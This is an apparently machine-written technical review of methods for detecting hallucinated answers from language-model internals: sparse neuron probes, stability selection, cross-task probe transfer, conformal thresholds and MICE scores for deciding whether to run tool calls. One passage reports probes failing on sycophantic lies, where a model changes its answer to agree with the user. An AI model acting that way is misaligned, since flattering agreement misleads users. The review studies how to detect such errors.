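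A classifier that ranked answers well on a new dataset didn't always have a usable threshold there. The BioASQ classifier's balanced accuracy was 0.502 on TriviaQA and 0.500 on NQ-Open, so it must have placed nearly all answers on the same side of the threshold. Its output would need recalibration on those datasets before anyone could read it as a probability.

One neuron, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was selected for Gemma on both TriviaQA and BioASQ, and for MedGemma on BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues propose it for further experiments but warn that it may only represent a group of correlated neurons. No neuron was selected for Gemma on all three datasets.

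### Suppressing the selected neurons

The remaining diagnostic sets the selected neurons' activations to zero. If these neurons help cause wrong answers, this should change the model's accuracy more than zeroing random neurons from the same layers. Zeroing the nine TriviaQA neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, and zeroing the seven BioASQ neurons lowered MedGemma's from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both changes were statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons have a larger causal effect than random ones.

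The Gemma result supports this only weakly. Suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy to 48.2%, a fall more than half as large as the 2.4-point drop from suppressing the selected neurons. The significance test compared suppression with no intervention, not with random suppression. Accuracy also fell, although suppressing neurons that promote hallucination should raise it. Vaddi and Vaddi ran a similar experiment on three other models and found no significant change in the hallucination rate (0.2 percentage points).

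A better control would suppress the unselected neurons that correlate most strongly with the selected ones. If this had the same effect as suppressing the selected neurons, the selected neurons would have no special role. Cavus and colleagues suggest this experiment but leave it for future work. They also acknowledge that they studied only one model family, did not check whether suppression damages the model's other abilities, and chose their thresholds by rule of thumb.

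### Selecting neurons by repeated fits

Stability selection runs a method such as the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps the features selected in a large fraction of the fits. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), who proposed it in *Stability Selection*, recommend about 100 halves and a cut-off between 60% and 90%.

They illustrated it with 115 bacterial samples and 4,088 gene measurements, a ratio of features to examples closer to that of neuron data than in most textbook cases. They shuffled all but six genes across the samples, which removed any real connection between those shuffled genes and the outcome. A lasso with its penalty chosen by cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. When they ranked genes by how often the lasso selected them, at least four of the six intact genes stood out clearly from the shuffled ones.

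Chen and colleagues applied stability selection to fabricated citations. They asked nine language models to write references from memory on 50 computer-science topics, then checked each reference's title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) against OpenAlex, a database of research publications. For unclear cases, they used a language model with web search. Two human annotators reviewed 200 of the labels and agreed with 93% of them.

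For the neuron analysis, they used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers of 27,648 feed-forward neurons, or 1,769,472 candidates. They averaged each neuron's CETT over the tokens of one field, such as the title, and used the averages to predict whether that field was wrong. The selection then took four steps for each field:

1. Choose the strength of an elastic net, with 80% of the penalty on L1, by weighing AUROC on validation data against the number of neurons kept.
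2. Refit the elastic net on 20 resamples, each half the size of the training data.
3. Keep the neurons selected in more than 60% of the fits, which means at least 13 of the 20.
4. Drop the neurons with negative weights, so that a larger contribution from any remaining neuron raises the predicted risk of an error.

The table gives the number of neurons kept and their distribution over early layers (0–21), middle layers (22–42) and late layers (43–63).

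| Field | Neurons kept | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 24.6% | 33.9% | 41.5% |
| Year | 129 | 16.3% | 37.2% | 46.5% |
| Authors | 78 | 12.8% | 60.3% | 26.9% |
| Venue | 51 | 49.0% | 19.6% | 31.4% |
| DOI | 30 | 66.7% | 23.3% | 10.0% |

### How many selections could be false

Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove a bound on the expected number of irrelevant features that survive stability selection. Let p be the number of candidates, q the average number of features selected per half-sample, π the cut-off (above one half), and V the number of irrelevant features kept. Then

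E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) · p)

With π = 0.6 and p = 1,769,472, the bound becomes q²/353,894. This is 0.03 false selections if each fit selects 100 neurons, 0.71 if each selects 500, and 2.8 if each selects 1,000.

Chen and colleagues state that the bound stays well below one, but this holds only if q is well under 595, and they don't report q. That seems likely for DOI, with 30 neurons kept, but less certain for titles. Each of the 224 neurons appeared in more than 60% of the fits, so together they add more than 134 to q. Neurons with negative weights and neurons that appeared only occasionally would add to that.

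The proof also needs two assumptions. The first is that the original method does no worse than random guessing, which is easy to accept. The second is exchangeability, which roughly means that the method is equally likely to select any irrelevant feature. Neurons probably violate this, because an irrelevant neuron that correlates with an informative one will be selected much more often than one that is nearly always inactive. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the assumption is stronger than one would wish and that real data may not satisfy it, though the bound held up well in their examples.

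Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, call the exchangeability assumption very strong. They also point out that the original bound applies to the average over every possible half-sample, of which there are 6,435 for just 15 examples, while users draw a small random selection. Their variant repeatedly splits the data into two non-overlapping halves. Its bound needs neither of the original bound's assumptions and holds for any number of splits. However, it limits the number of features kept that the original method would rarely select, and these are not necessarily irrelevant. Twenty fits would make ten such pairs, so Chen and colleagues could have used this variant without running more fits.

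A separate check repeated the whole procedure with randomly shuffled labels, and no neuron passed the 60% cut-off. This is good evidence that the selected neurons aren't just fitting noise. It doesn't rule out a confounder, because shuffling breaks every connection between the neurons and the labels, including indirect ones. Qwen's roughly 12,000 references cover only 50 topics, each prompted 24 times with different citation styles and list lengths, so the same well-known papers may recur many times. A neuron that responds to a topic on which the model is often wrong could then be selected in almost every half-sample. Sampling whole topics instead of individual references would give a stricter test.

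### Correlated neurons split the vote

Stability selection can also discard useful neurons. If two neurons carry the same signal and L1 selects one of them at random in each fit, each appears in about 10 of 20 fits. Both miss the cut-off of 13, although every fit uses one of them.

Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove that when two highly correlated features are equally good stand-ins for a hidden variable, the lasso tends to pick one of them, each with equal probability, and leave out the other until much later. In a simulation, they gave the lasso ten such stand-ins, ten weaker but independent signals and 80 noise features. The lasso selected many of the weaker signals more often than the stand-ins, even though each stand-in was a better predictor. For most model sizes, features chosen by stability selection predicted new data worse than features chosen by the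 plain lasso.

The elastic net reduces this problem because its L2 part makes correlated neurons more likely to be selected together. Chen and colleagues put only 20% of the penalty on L2, so they may still have lost neurons from large groups. Faletto and Bien instead group correlated features first and count how often a fit selects at least one member of a group. In the two-neuron example, the group would appear in all 20 fits. For H-neurons, this method would support the claim that a particular group predicts errors, which is more defensible than the claim that a particular neuron does.

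### Whether the citation neurons are specific to a field

Chen and colleagues call their selections "field-specific hallucination neurons". The main evidence that errors in different fields have different internal signals comes from another kind of probe, a dense, L2-penalised logistic regression on hidden states. This probe had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field it was trained on, but between 0.46 and 0.59, close to chance, on the other fields.

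This result doesn't directly show that the sparse neurons are field-specific, because the probe used different features and a different penalty. It also doesn't establish that the errors have different causes. A probe trained on title tokens may fail on year tokens simply because titles are made of words and years are made of digits. The year probe also worked best at layer 2 of 64, where the model has done very little processing, which suggests that it relied partly on the year itself. In a repeat on Mistral-Small-24B, transfer between fields was noticeably higher, so the near-chance result may be specific to Qwen.

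Suppression gave mixed results. Setting the title neurons to zero raised title accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8%, while suppressing random neurons lowered it to 59.9%. But each condition covered only about 100 references, and a gain of 6.5 points is little more than one standard error. Suppressing the venue neurons lowered venue accuracy from 41.2% to 35.1%, which was no better than suppressing random neurons. Amplifying the title neurons fourfold cut title accuracy to 4.7%, but it also cut author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, which looks more like general damage than an effect on titles. Chen and colleagues note that their conclusions are limited by the use of a single model, the restriction to computer science and the small number of fields.

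### What instability does to the score

If the list of selected neurons changes when the regression is refitted, that undermines claims about individual neurons, such as the claim that neuron 4146 explains hallucination. Neither study shows that the selected neurons matter more than the ones L1 happened to leave out.

As with identical features, the confidence score changes much less than the list of selected neurons. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (Zhang, Bien and Taeb, 2025) gives an example of two models for breast-cancer prognosis that use two genes each and have none in common, so their Jaccard similarity is 0. But each gene in one model is highly correlated with a gene in the other (0.974 and 0.994), and the two models make very similar predictions. The paper proposes measuring the overlap between the sets of predictions that two groups of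 features can produce. For a single pair of features, this measure equals the squared correlation, which is 0.95 and 0.99 here.

Repeated runs of the H-neuron classifier are consistent with redundancy where the signal is strong. The AUROC was 0.811 and 0.820 in two runs on TriviaQA, and 0.974 and 0.969 on BioASQ. But on NQ-Open it was 0.628 and 0.702, so a weak classifier's AUROC can vary along with its neurons. The BERT experiment also points to redundancy, because a dense probe on all 9,216 coordinates kept most of its accuracy when Blicharz and Grunwald replaced the selected coordinates with their average values.

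Two classifiers could both have an AUROC of 0.81 and still give the same answer different probabilities, such as 60% and 85%. To check for this, a developer could fit the probe on several resamples and compare the probabilities that each fit gives to the same held-out answers. If they differ, averaging the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)) from all the fits gives a steadier score. The average is still a linear probe, and it uses every neuron selected in any of the fits, so five fits with ten neurons each would need at most 50 neurons.

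The choice between correlated neurons may matter more on unfamiliar questions. Two neurons that rise and fall together on TriviaQA can substitute for each other there, but they may not stay correlated on legal or medical questions. Two probes that give almost identical scores on the training dataset could then give different scores on a new one, so the comparison between resampled fits should include answers to the kind of questions the score will be used for.

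## Sparse probes trained on seven tasks and tested on each other

A probe can keep working after refitting changes which neurons (here, coordinates of the hidden state) it uses, as long as the questions stay similar. Azizian and colleagues at Apple trained L1 and L2 probes on seven datasets, compared their weights, and tested the L2 probes on each other's data. Most L2 probes did much worse on unfamiliar tasks, and L1 probes for different tasks kept mostly different neurons.

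### One layer, 3,584 candidates

The NQ and SimpleQA datasets contain general-knowledge questions. TriviaQA and SQuAD also cover general topics but supply a passage to read. BioASQ covers biology, SVAMP has simple arithmetic problems, and GSM8K has harder math word problems.

The main model was Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, whose hidden state has 3,584 coordinates. The main probes read the last layer at the stop token that ends each answer. Azizian and colleagues repeated the experiments one token earlier, at 75% of the network's depth, and on Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, with similar results.

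Within each task, the sparse L1 probes ranked answers about as well as the L2 probes. Azizian and colleagues also chart AUROC against the share of weights at zero, but they give no numerical values. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) report values for a similar experiment with three models and three other datasets in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. They used L1 to select neurons and then fitted an L2 probe to the selection. With 200 neurons, about 5% of the hidden state, the probe kept 98.3% of the full probe's AUROC. A probe on 100 random neurons reached an AUROC of 0.840, compared with an average of 0.952 for full probes. Their probes judged ready-made right and wrong answers, so judging a model's own answers might need more neurons.

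### Overlap, angle and transfer

The L2 probes transferred among three similar tasks, TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, while biology and mathematics remained isolated. The L1 supports followed the same pattern, overlapping by more than 30% for TriviaQA and NQ but by less than 15% for most pairs.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many neurons each probe kept. If two probes each kept 538 of the 3,584 neurons at random, they would share about 81, or 15% of each probe's neurons. If each kept only 50 at random, they would share 1.4% on average, so a 15% overlap would indicate substantial sharing.

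Azizian and colleagues compared the L2 probes by the cosine similarity of their weight vectors, since these probes have no zero weights to compare. The similarity was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ and below 0.5 for most other pairs. Probes with more similar weights lost less AUROC on each other's tasks. The correlation was 0.59, so similarity accounts for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

The reported p-value of 0.000038 makes this evidence look stronger than it is. It matches a test that treats the 42 combinations of training and test task as independent points, but each pair of tasks contributes the same cosine twice, and each task appears in 12 of the 42 points.

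The paper's title calls the geometries "orthogonal", which is also too strong for some of these pairs. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so probes with a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 are far more similar than chance would produce.

### Different neurons, possibly the same signal

Azizian and colleagues conclude that language models probably have several geometries of truth that can't be reconciled. The disjoint supports are weak evidence for this because supports can differ greatly even within one task. Lee and colleagues found that only 4 of the top 20 neurons recurred across cross-validation folds of the same data, though any two folds would share more than four if this counts only neurons that made the top 20 in every fold. The H-neuron classifiers for BioASQ and NQ-Open also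 shared no neurons, yet one of them transferred well to the other's dataset.

Suppose neurons A and B have equal variance and a correlation of 0.95. One probe puts all its weight on A and another puts all its weight on B. The probes have no neurons in common and the cosine between their weight vectors is 0, but their scores have a correlation of 0.95.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a measure that handles this case correctly. For weight vectors w₁ and w₂, and the covariance matrix Σ of the hidden states in the test data, it is

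weighted cosine = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √( w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂ )

In the two-neuron example, the weighted cosine equals 0.95. The formula also gives less influence to directions in which the hidden states barely vary, where large differences in weight hardly affect the scores. In tests on Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues argue that the modest correlation of 0.59 in the seven-task study reflects the same limitation of the ordinary cosine.

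The 98% is less surprising given that the weighted cosine is the correlation between the scores two probes give to the same test data. If one probe was trained for that data and ranks it well, a probe with similar scores will rank it well too. The weighted cosine shows that low overlap and low unweighted cosine are poor guides to transfer, but it doesn't explain why two probes produce different scores.

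Redundant neurons can't fully explain the seven-task results either. If neurons A and B stayed interchangeable on a new task, the probe would transfer whichever one L1 had picked. L2 probes also failed to transfer, even though L2 doesn't choose arbitrarily between near-copies. The failed transfers are therefore much better evidence of task dependence than the fact that the probes selected non-overlapping sets of neurons.

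A failed transfer doesn't prove that the model's errors on two tasks have different mechanisms. Like P(IK), a probe may partly track how hard a question is. Such a probe could fail to transfer even if the model had one common internal signal of being wrong, because the signs of difficulty would differ between tasks, from obscure names in trivia to long chains of steps in mathematics. Successful transfer doesn't prove that two tasks share a mechanism either, since, as Cavus and colleagues point out, a probe can transfer because the signal is spread across the network.

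### Training on mixtures of tasks

A probe trained on one task may learn both general and task-specific signals. Training on several tasks should favor the general ones. Azizian and colleagues tried several ways of training on multiple tasks, using L2 regularization for the linear probes.

The researchers first trained a linear probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh. It did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh task. They also tried a system of 16 small neural networks with a gate that learned which to use for each answer. It only matched the linear probe trained on the same six tasks, even when the researchers used the test task to choose the system's settings.

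Next, they allowed the probe to use labels from the target task but restricted its weights to a combination of the other six probes:

w = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₆w₆

Even with six fitted coefficients α and an intercept, the combination of the other probes performed worse than the task's own probe. Some of the useful signal must therefore lie outside the directions the other probes had learned. A shared signal could still account for whatever performance the combination achieved.

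A probe trained on all seven tasks came much closer, falling only slightly short of the seven specialised probes. Adding the weights of those seven probes worked about as well. This shows that the probes mostly don't conflict, which is compatible with either independent or shared directions. Azizian and colleagues interpret it as further evidence of orthogonality, arguing that overlapping directions would interfere with each other. But directions interfere only if they conflict. Seven identical probes would add up to one probe with weights seven times as large, which would rank every answer exactly as before.

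Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern but interpreted it differently. Their probes transferred well among five kinds of true and false statements: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The probes mostly failed, with an AUROC of around 0.55, on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. Probes trained on all the domains together performed well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and task-specific directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one domain may miss the general ones.

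Both studies therefore found that one linear probe can cover many tasks if its training data includes them. The evidence conflicts on whether a probe also works on tasks it was not trained on, which is a harder test. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several question-answering datasets and tested them on one left out of training. The table compares their average AUROC on SciQ (science), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (fact-checking) with that of probes trained only on TruthfulQA.

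| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on several other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.509 | 0.561 |

Joint training helped all five instruction-tuned models considerably, but had little effect on GPT-2 Large, an older base model. The results differ from those of Azizian and colleagues, perhaps because the tasks were more similar and included no mathematics. Cho and colleagues also gave the models prepared right and wrong answers instead of having them write their own. In TruthfulQA, each question came with both kinds, so a probe couldn't do well just by recognising hard questions. The averages leave out a fifth dataset, HaluEval, on which the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, ranking wrong answers above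 right ones more often than not.

### How similar the tasks need to be

The strongest evidence against task dependence is in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025). Bao, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on simple true and false statements about subjects such as cities, animals and inventors, then tested them on MMLU and TriviaQA answers with Llama-3.1-8B. These probes generally ranked MMLU answers better than probes trained on MMLU did. However, the MMLU probes had only about 4,000 training examples for 4,096 hidden-state coordinates, so they may have been a weak comparison.

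Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter sampled TriviaQA answers, 55.3% of which were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right. By these figures, it kept about 93% of the right answers but also accepted about 65% of the wrong ones. The signal transfers, but a user would still need to check many of the accepted answers.

Mathematics is a more consistent obstacle to transfer. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained probes to predict success from the question alone, and those trained on TriviaQA stayed near chance on GSM8K however many training examples they had. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, suggest that the number of steps matters more than the subject. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on single-operation sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about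 cities. Transfer was poor when statements about cities required counting. A probe trained on statements about two cities scored 0.57 on statements about how many of five cities were in a given country, while a probe trained on those counting statements scored 0.82.

The choice of layer can also make a probe look less general than it is. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards, but by the middle layers it ranked them correctly. Azizian and colleagues tested two depths, both in the last quarter of the network, so this early-layer problem is unlikely to explain their results.

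Smaller changes between datasets have mixed effects. In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026), probes trained on TriviaQA were only 5 to 16 percentage points worse on two other question-answering datasets than probes trained on those datasets. But probes can transfer poorly even when both datasets include the same task. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), the training dataset included summaries, yet AUROC on summaries from another dataset was only 0.643 to 0.704. Within medicine, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that switching to another exam collection reduced probe performance more than changing the medical specialty or the style of language.

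Sparse probes have shown the same dependence on the task. The L1 classifiers that Vaddi and Vaddi trained on feed-forward neurons fell close to chance across six domains, and the trajectory probes beat MSP on only some of the datasets held out from training. These studies did not compare L1 and L2 probes on the same unfamiliar tasks, so we don't know whether L1 itself makes transfer worse.

### Conformal prediction as a fallback

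Azizian and colleagues also tried using conformal prediction to make the probes more cautious on unfamiliar tasks. They trained each probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh. Conformal prediction uses held-out labelled answers to set a threshold that keeps a chosen error rate below a limit, provided that new answers resemble the held-out ones. Here, the limit was a false positive rate of 30%, so a probe should accept at most 30% of wrong answers.

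The table compares the default threshold, standard conformal prediction and a version designed for multiple tasks. Recall is the share of right answers accepted.

| Threshold | Mean false positive rate | 80th percentile | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Standard conformal | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Multi-task conformal | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Standard conformal prediction met the limit on average, but in a fifth of the tests the probe accepted 47% or more of the wrong answers. The guarantee doesn't cover new tasks because they don't resemble the held-out data. The multi-task version stayed below the limit much more reliably, but it rejected about three quarters of the right answers.

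If 600 of 1,000 answers are right, then at these average rates the standard method accepts 336 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so 77% of the accepted answers are right. The multi-task method accepts 144 right and 36 wrong, or 80% right. It gains three percentage points but accepts fewer than half as many answers. A stricter threshold can reduce the number of errors, but it doesn't change how the method ranks the answers, so a poor ranking stays poor.

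### One score for every task

These results make a single confidence score plausible for a known set of tasks and risky for other tasks, but the evidence for the known set comes from dense probes. If seven sparse probes use mostly different neurons, adding them together would produce a probe much less sparse than any of them. An L1 probe trained on all seven tasks might find a smaller shared set, but Azizian and colleagues didn't report that experiment.

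Ranking answers well within each task also isn't enough to put them all on one probability scale, because error rates differ between tasks. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, 93% of answers to scientific questions were hallucinated, compared with 2.5% for commonsense questions. Suppose the internal signals triple the odds that an answer is right. The probability then rises from 7% to 18% on the scientific questions and from 97.5% to 99.2% on the commonsense questions. A single score therefore has to account for the task's error rate as well as the evidence about the answer.

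Azizian and colleagues found that hidden states cluster more distinctly by task than by whether the answer is right, so a joint probe could learn these error rates. But it couldn't learn the error rate of a task missing from its training data. A developer would need labelled answers from that task to set the level of the scores, and could use the same labels to check whether the probe tends to rank right answers above wrong ones.

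## MICE: combining a few dozen layer-level signals without sparsity

Every sparse probe described so far started with at least several hundred candidate features. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) instead summarises each layer of a language model in a single number, which gives 28 or 32 features for 1,500 labelled examples. With around 50 examples per feature, there is little need to drop features, so its model-internal confidence estimators (MICE) use them all, in either L2 logistic regression or a random forest.

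MICE is designed for tool calls, which are commands that a language model writes for other software to run. A wrong call to a tennis database misinforms the user, but a wrong file command can erase a disk. The score therefore has to help decide whether to run the call.

### A draft from every layer

Subramani and colleagues expected a call that took shape gradually over the later layers to be more reliable than one that changed abruptly near the end. To measure this, they used the logit lens, a technique for reading text out of intermediate layers. The model first writes its call as usual. At each position, the output matrix W normally converts only the last layer's hidden state into a score for every possible token. Hidden states have the same size at every layer, so W can also convert the earlier ones:

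draft token t at layer i = the token with the highest score in hᵢ,ₜ₋₁ W

Here hᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is the hidden state of layer i at the position before token t. This gives one draft per layer, with as many tokens as the final call. Each draft token depends on the preceding tokens of the final call, so an early layer's mistakes don't carry over to the rest of its draft.

When asked about the chance of rain in Sydney over the next five days, Llama3-8B produced unrelated fragments at layers 5 and 15. Words such as "weather" and "Sydney" appeared at layer 25. The output at layer 31 had the right number of days but a garbled format, and the final layer, 32, produced a complete call to a forecasting tool.

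BERTScore then compares each draft with the final call. It runs both texts through a separate language model, matches similar tokens and averages their similarity. The last feature is the raw confidence, the product of the probabilities of the call's tokens, excluding formatting that appears in every call. A 32-layer model therefore has 31 similarities and one raw confidence. Llama3.2-3B has 28 layers and 28 features.

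The examples came from a synthetic dataset covering 50 tools, with 30 training examples for each tool and 750 test examples overall. A call counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so harmless differences in wording counted as errors. The random forest averaged 1,000 decision trees, each of which split the examples by comparing features with thresholds. Unlike logistic regression, a random forest can learn that one feature matters only when another is high.

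### Smooth ECE

Subramani and colleagues measured calibration with smooth ECE, because ordinary ECE can change sharply when the scores barely move. For example, if a probe gives every answer a score of 0.5 and half the answers are right, ECE is zero. If the scores then shift to 0.501 for the right answers and 0.499 for the wrong ones, and two bins meet at 0.5, ECE jumps to 0.499.

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a moving average. Each answer has a residual yᵢ − pᵢ, the outcome minus the confidence, and a bell curve K of width σ spreads it over nearby confidence values:

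smECE(σ) = ∫ | (1/n) Σᵢ K(t, pᵢ) · (yᵢ − pᵢ) | dt

The integral runs over t from 0 to 1, and the bell curve reflects at both ends so that none of its weight falls outside the range. Neighbouring residuals of opposite sign cancel as they would within a bin, but there are no bin boundaries to separate them.

The user doesn't choose the width σ. Smooth ECE falls as σ rises, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that σ is set to the value that equals the resulting smooth ECE. In the example above, that value is about 0.02, which is much more sensible than 0.499 for a change of 0.001 in each score. Like ordinary ECE, however, smooth ECE is zero for a constant score equal to the model's accuracy.

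### When to run a call

To measure usefulness, Subramani and colleagues introduced expected tool-calling utility. Running a right call earns 1 credit, running a wrong one costs c credits, and not running a call earns nothing. If the probability that the call is right is p, running it earns on average

p · 1 − (1 − p) · c

The expected value of a call is positive when p > c / (1 + c). If an error loses nine times what a success earns, the threshold is 9/10 = 0.9. A call with a 95% chance of being right is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 credits on average, while one with an 85% chance is worth 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.5.

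The same reasoning works if holding back a call has good or bad effects of its own. Let G be how much better it is to run a correct call than to hold it back, and L how much better it is to hold back an incorrect call than to run it. The rule is then to run the call when p > L / (G + L).

The rule depends on calibration. If calls scored at 0.95 are right only 80% of the time, a user who runs them loses an average of one credit per call at c = 9.

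Expected tool-calling utility is the average number of credits per test call when a user follows this rule. Subramani and colleagues report it for error penalties of 1/9, 1 and 9, which give thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. They also average it over thresholds from 0.001 to 0.999.

### Equal calibration, unequal utility

The table compares MICE with raw confidence and two recalibrated versions of it. The histogram version replaces each raw confidence with the accuracy of the training examples in the same bin, and the kernel version uses a smooth average instead.

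| Model | Estimator | Smooth ECE | Utility at 0.5 | Utility at 0.9 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Raw confidence | 0.184 | 0.015 | −0.323 | 0.001 |
| | Histogram | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.000 | 0.110 |
| | Kernel | 0.039 | 0.027 | 0.000 | 0.118 |
| | MICE, logistic | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| | MICE, forest | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.024 | 0.144 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Raw confidence | 0.229 | −0.129 | −0.579 | −0.127 |
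| | Histogram | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| | Kernel | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.063 |
| | MICE, logistic | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.000 | 0.071 |
| | MICE, forest | 0.032 | 0.072 | 0.023 | 0.104 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Raw confidence | 0.312 | −0.209 | −1.528 | −0.458 |
| | Histogram | 0.036 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.057 |
| | Kernel | 0.027 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.057 |
| | MICE, logistic | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.073 |
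| | MICE, forest | 0.041 | 0.071 | 0.013 | 0.095 |

The four fitted estimators are about equally well calibrated, with no significant differences in smooth ECE. Their utility differs because some separate right calls from wrong ones better. On Llama3-8B, average utility is 0.144 for the forest, 0.125 for logistic regression and 0.110 for the histogram. Raw confidence overstates accuracy so much that following it at a threshold of 0.9 is worse than never running a call.

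At a threshold of 0.1, the estimators barely differ because running every call is nearly optimal. Several score 0.356 on Llama3-8B, the same score as running every call if 42% of the calls were right (0.42 − 0.58/9). The corresponding accuracy for the other two models is about 31%.

These accuracies put the averages in context. A constant score equal to the accuracy a leads a user to run every call at thresholds below a and none above it. Its average utility is

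a + (1 − a) · ln(1 − a)

or about 0.104, 0.056 and 0.054 for the three models. A perfect score would earn a itself. The forest covers 13% to 19% of the distance between the two, logistic regression 6% to 8%, and the histogram at most 2%. MICE is a real improvement, but most of the possible benefit remains out of reach.

The gains over recalibrated raw confidence are much smaller at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.5. At 0.9, logistic regression scores exactly zero on all three models, as it would if it never recommended running a call. The forest's score of 0.024 on Llama3-8B is 18 credits over 750 calls, which could come from running 27 correct calls and one wrong one.

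### Which inputs matter

Subramani and colleagues also refitted both classifiers on parts of the input. The table gives average utility.

| Inputs | Logistic, Llama3 | Logistic, 3.1 | Logistic, 3.2 | Forest, Llama3 | Forest, 3.1 | Forest, 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence only | 0.120 | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.003 | −0.012 | 0.010 |
| Layer similarities only | 0.108 | 0.061 | 0.071 | 0.129 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
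| First half of layers + confidence | 0.122 | 0.065 | 0.072 | 0.127 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| Second half of layers + confidence | 0.124 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.143 | 0.098 | 0.084 |
| Everything | 0.125 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.144 | 0.104 | 0.095 |

Most of the logistic model's utility comes from raw confidence. Using it as the only input amounts to Platt scaling with an L2 penalty, and adding all the layer similarities raises utility by only 0.005 to 0.016. This resembles the Bayesian Linear Lens result on Llama, where a probe on internal signals added little to the output probability.

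The forest does very badly with raw confidence alone, probably because deep trees with a single feature memorise the training examples. But it beats the full logistic model on all three language models when given only the layer similarities, so the layers contain information about errors that a weighted sum of the similarities misses.

Subramani and colleagues did not try an L1 penalty, but they did test removing half the layers, which is a crude form of sparsity. Without the first half, logistic regression loses only 0.001 on the two 8-billion-parameter models, where the early drafts are mostly noise. On Llama3.2-3B it loses 0.009, and both classifiers do better there with only the first half than with only the second. The weights showed no clear pattern across layers, and they suggest that the data may not determine the weights, which is a common problem when features are correlated.

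### Fewer labels and unseen tools

With up to about 150 training examples, kernel recalibration of raw confidence worked best on Llama3-8B. It has only one input, so it needs few examples, but more data didn't improve it further. Logistic regression did poorly with few examples and overtook kernel recalibration only with larger training sets. The forest did better with 300 examples than kernel recalibration did with all 1,500.

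To test unseen tools, Subramani and colleagues trained MICE on 49 tools and tested it on the fiftieth, repeating this for every tool. The logistic model's average utility fell by about 0.01 on each language model, to 0.114, 0.061 and 0.064. The forest's fell by between 0.031 and 0.048, to 0.096, 0.073 and 0.049. On Llama3-8B and Llama3.2-3B, the forest's utility was slightly below that of a constant score.

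Much of the forest's advantage thus depends on having training examples from the same tool, possibly because typical similarities differ between tools, so a forest can identify a familiar tool and learn its error rate. Neither version of MICE differed significantly from the recalibrated baselines in this test, although the baselines had training examples from all 50 tools.

### Cheaper summaries of each layer

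A later overview, *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026), lists the main limitations of MICE: BERTScore requires a compute-intensive second model, and the experiments cover one model family and one task. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal et al., 2026) replaces BERTScore with the cosine similarity between each layer's average hidden state and the last layer's. This needs no second model and still gives one number per layer.

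They also changed the measure of utility to give credit for holding back a wrong call. At threshold τ, the new measure, EURO, is

EURO = ( (1 − τ) · right calls run + τ · wrong calls held back ) / ( (1 − τ) · all right calls + τ · all wrong calls )

A perfect score earns 1. If half the outputs are right, a constant score averages 0.75 over all thresholds, so values in the 0.7s can be less impressive than they look. At a given threshold, EURO and expected tool-calling utility always rank two estimators in the same order if both estimators score the same outputs. The rankings can differ only after averaging over thresholds.

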